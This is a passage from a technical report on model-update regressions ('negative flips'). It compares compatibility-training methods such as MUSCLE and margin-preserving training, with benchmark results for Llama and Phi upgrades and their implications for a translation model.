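Fallback requires a service to keep the old model running. Researchers have tried to train new models to keep more of the old one's correct answers, which would make fallback unnecessary. Most of this work began with image classifiers. Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the new classifier imitate the old one on images that the old one got right. Gated fusion, a 2023 method by Lai and colleagues for language tasks, learns how to combine the two models' predictions for each input. It is closer to a fallback than to a replacement, since both models still have to run.

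MUSCLE (Echterhoff et al., 2024) needs the old model only during training. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a model to one task. For each token of the training text, the method checks whether the adapter's most likely prediction is correct. If it is, training pulls the adapter toward the new model's predictions, and if not, toward the old model's.

The table shows the share of all test inputs that regressed, without and with this training. On the first three tests, a regression is a negative flip. On SAMSum, a set of dialogues to summarize, it is any drop in ROUGE-1. This score counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one.

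| Test | Llama 1 to Llama 2 | Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 10.3% → 6.1% | 3.1% → 3.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 11.6% → 7.6% | 6.2% → 6.1% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 8.5% → 7.6% | 5.9% → 4.2% |
| SAMSum (summaries) | 49.0% → 41.2% | 54.7% → 39.7% |

The best-known result is a 40% reduction in negative flips for Llama on HellaSwag. But the extra training also raised the new model's accuracy on that test from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors, including negative flips. Yan and colleagues' relative flip rate, which adjusts for accuracy, fell from about 52% to 41%. More than half of the reduction therefore came from higher accuracy, and the rest from greater agreement with the old model.

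The Phi upgrade is more relevant because the new model was also larger. In that upgrade, MUSCLE barely changed the flip rate on the two multiple-choice tests. Echterhoff and colleagues found that the method works best when the old and new models are about equally accurate. When an 8-billion-parameter translator replaces a 0.6-billion-parameter one, the accuracy gap may be too large for MUSCLE to work well.

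#### Newer methods

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that must learn new categories without forgetting old ones. Adding categories tends to shrink the margin by which the correct category's score exceeds the runner-up's, so a small change can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their method protects the margins of the old categories and makes the new classifier learn from both the old model and a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it reduced negative flips from 9.2% to 6.1% of images without raising the overall error rate. The best version of positive-congruent training reached 7.2% in the same comparison.

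*Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes replacing the parts of an updated language model that make it worse at a task, without retraining the rest. This assumes that each task depends on a few layers. That may be reasonable for a whole task, such as summarizing, but it is harder to believe that one set of layers is responsible for misreading "WA" and nothing else.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to abstention, or declining to answer. It aims to make a model decline more unanswerable questions while limiting how many of its previously correct answers it loses. A translator needs something similar for unclear abbreviations. Training a larger model to keep "WA" whenever it is unsure would be easy to overdo, and a limit on lost correct translations could stop it from leaving clear abbreviations untranslated too.

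Another option is to blend the old and new models by averaging their weights, and Zhang and colleagues' release procedure can choose among such blends. But both models must have the same number and arrangement of weights, so a small translator can't be blended with one more than ten times its size.

#### Errors in free text

Most of these methods assume an answer is either right or wrong, but a translation can be mostly good and still contain one serious error.

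The SAMSum results are the best evidence that compatibility training can affect free text. The share of summaries that scored worse fell by up to 27%, and in the Phi upgrade the average drop shrank by 3.4 points. But ROUGE-1 counts shared words, so a summary that names the wrong person loses about as much as one that uses a harmless synonym. The results therefore don't show that the training removed serious errors. The average score also rose in every upgrade, which would have reduced the number of lower-scoring summaries anyway.

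A related problem is that MUSCLE's training rule treats any token that differs from the training text as wrong, even if the token would begin an equally good sentence. In translation, this would pull the new model toward the old model's wording in many places where the difference is harmless. It might prevent some wrong expansions, because the old model would favor copying the letters, but it could also bring back the literal phrasing the upgrade was meant to improve. The rule could act directly only on names that occur in the training text.

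For translation, developers could instead find serious regressions by hand, then train the new model to prefer the old translation in those cases and its own translation elsewhere. At the rate in the translation study, they would examine about 14 sentences to find each severe loss, and some of those losses would turn out to be harmless paraphrases.
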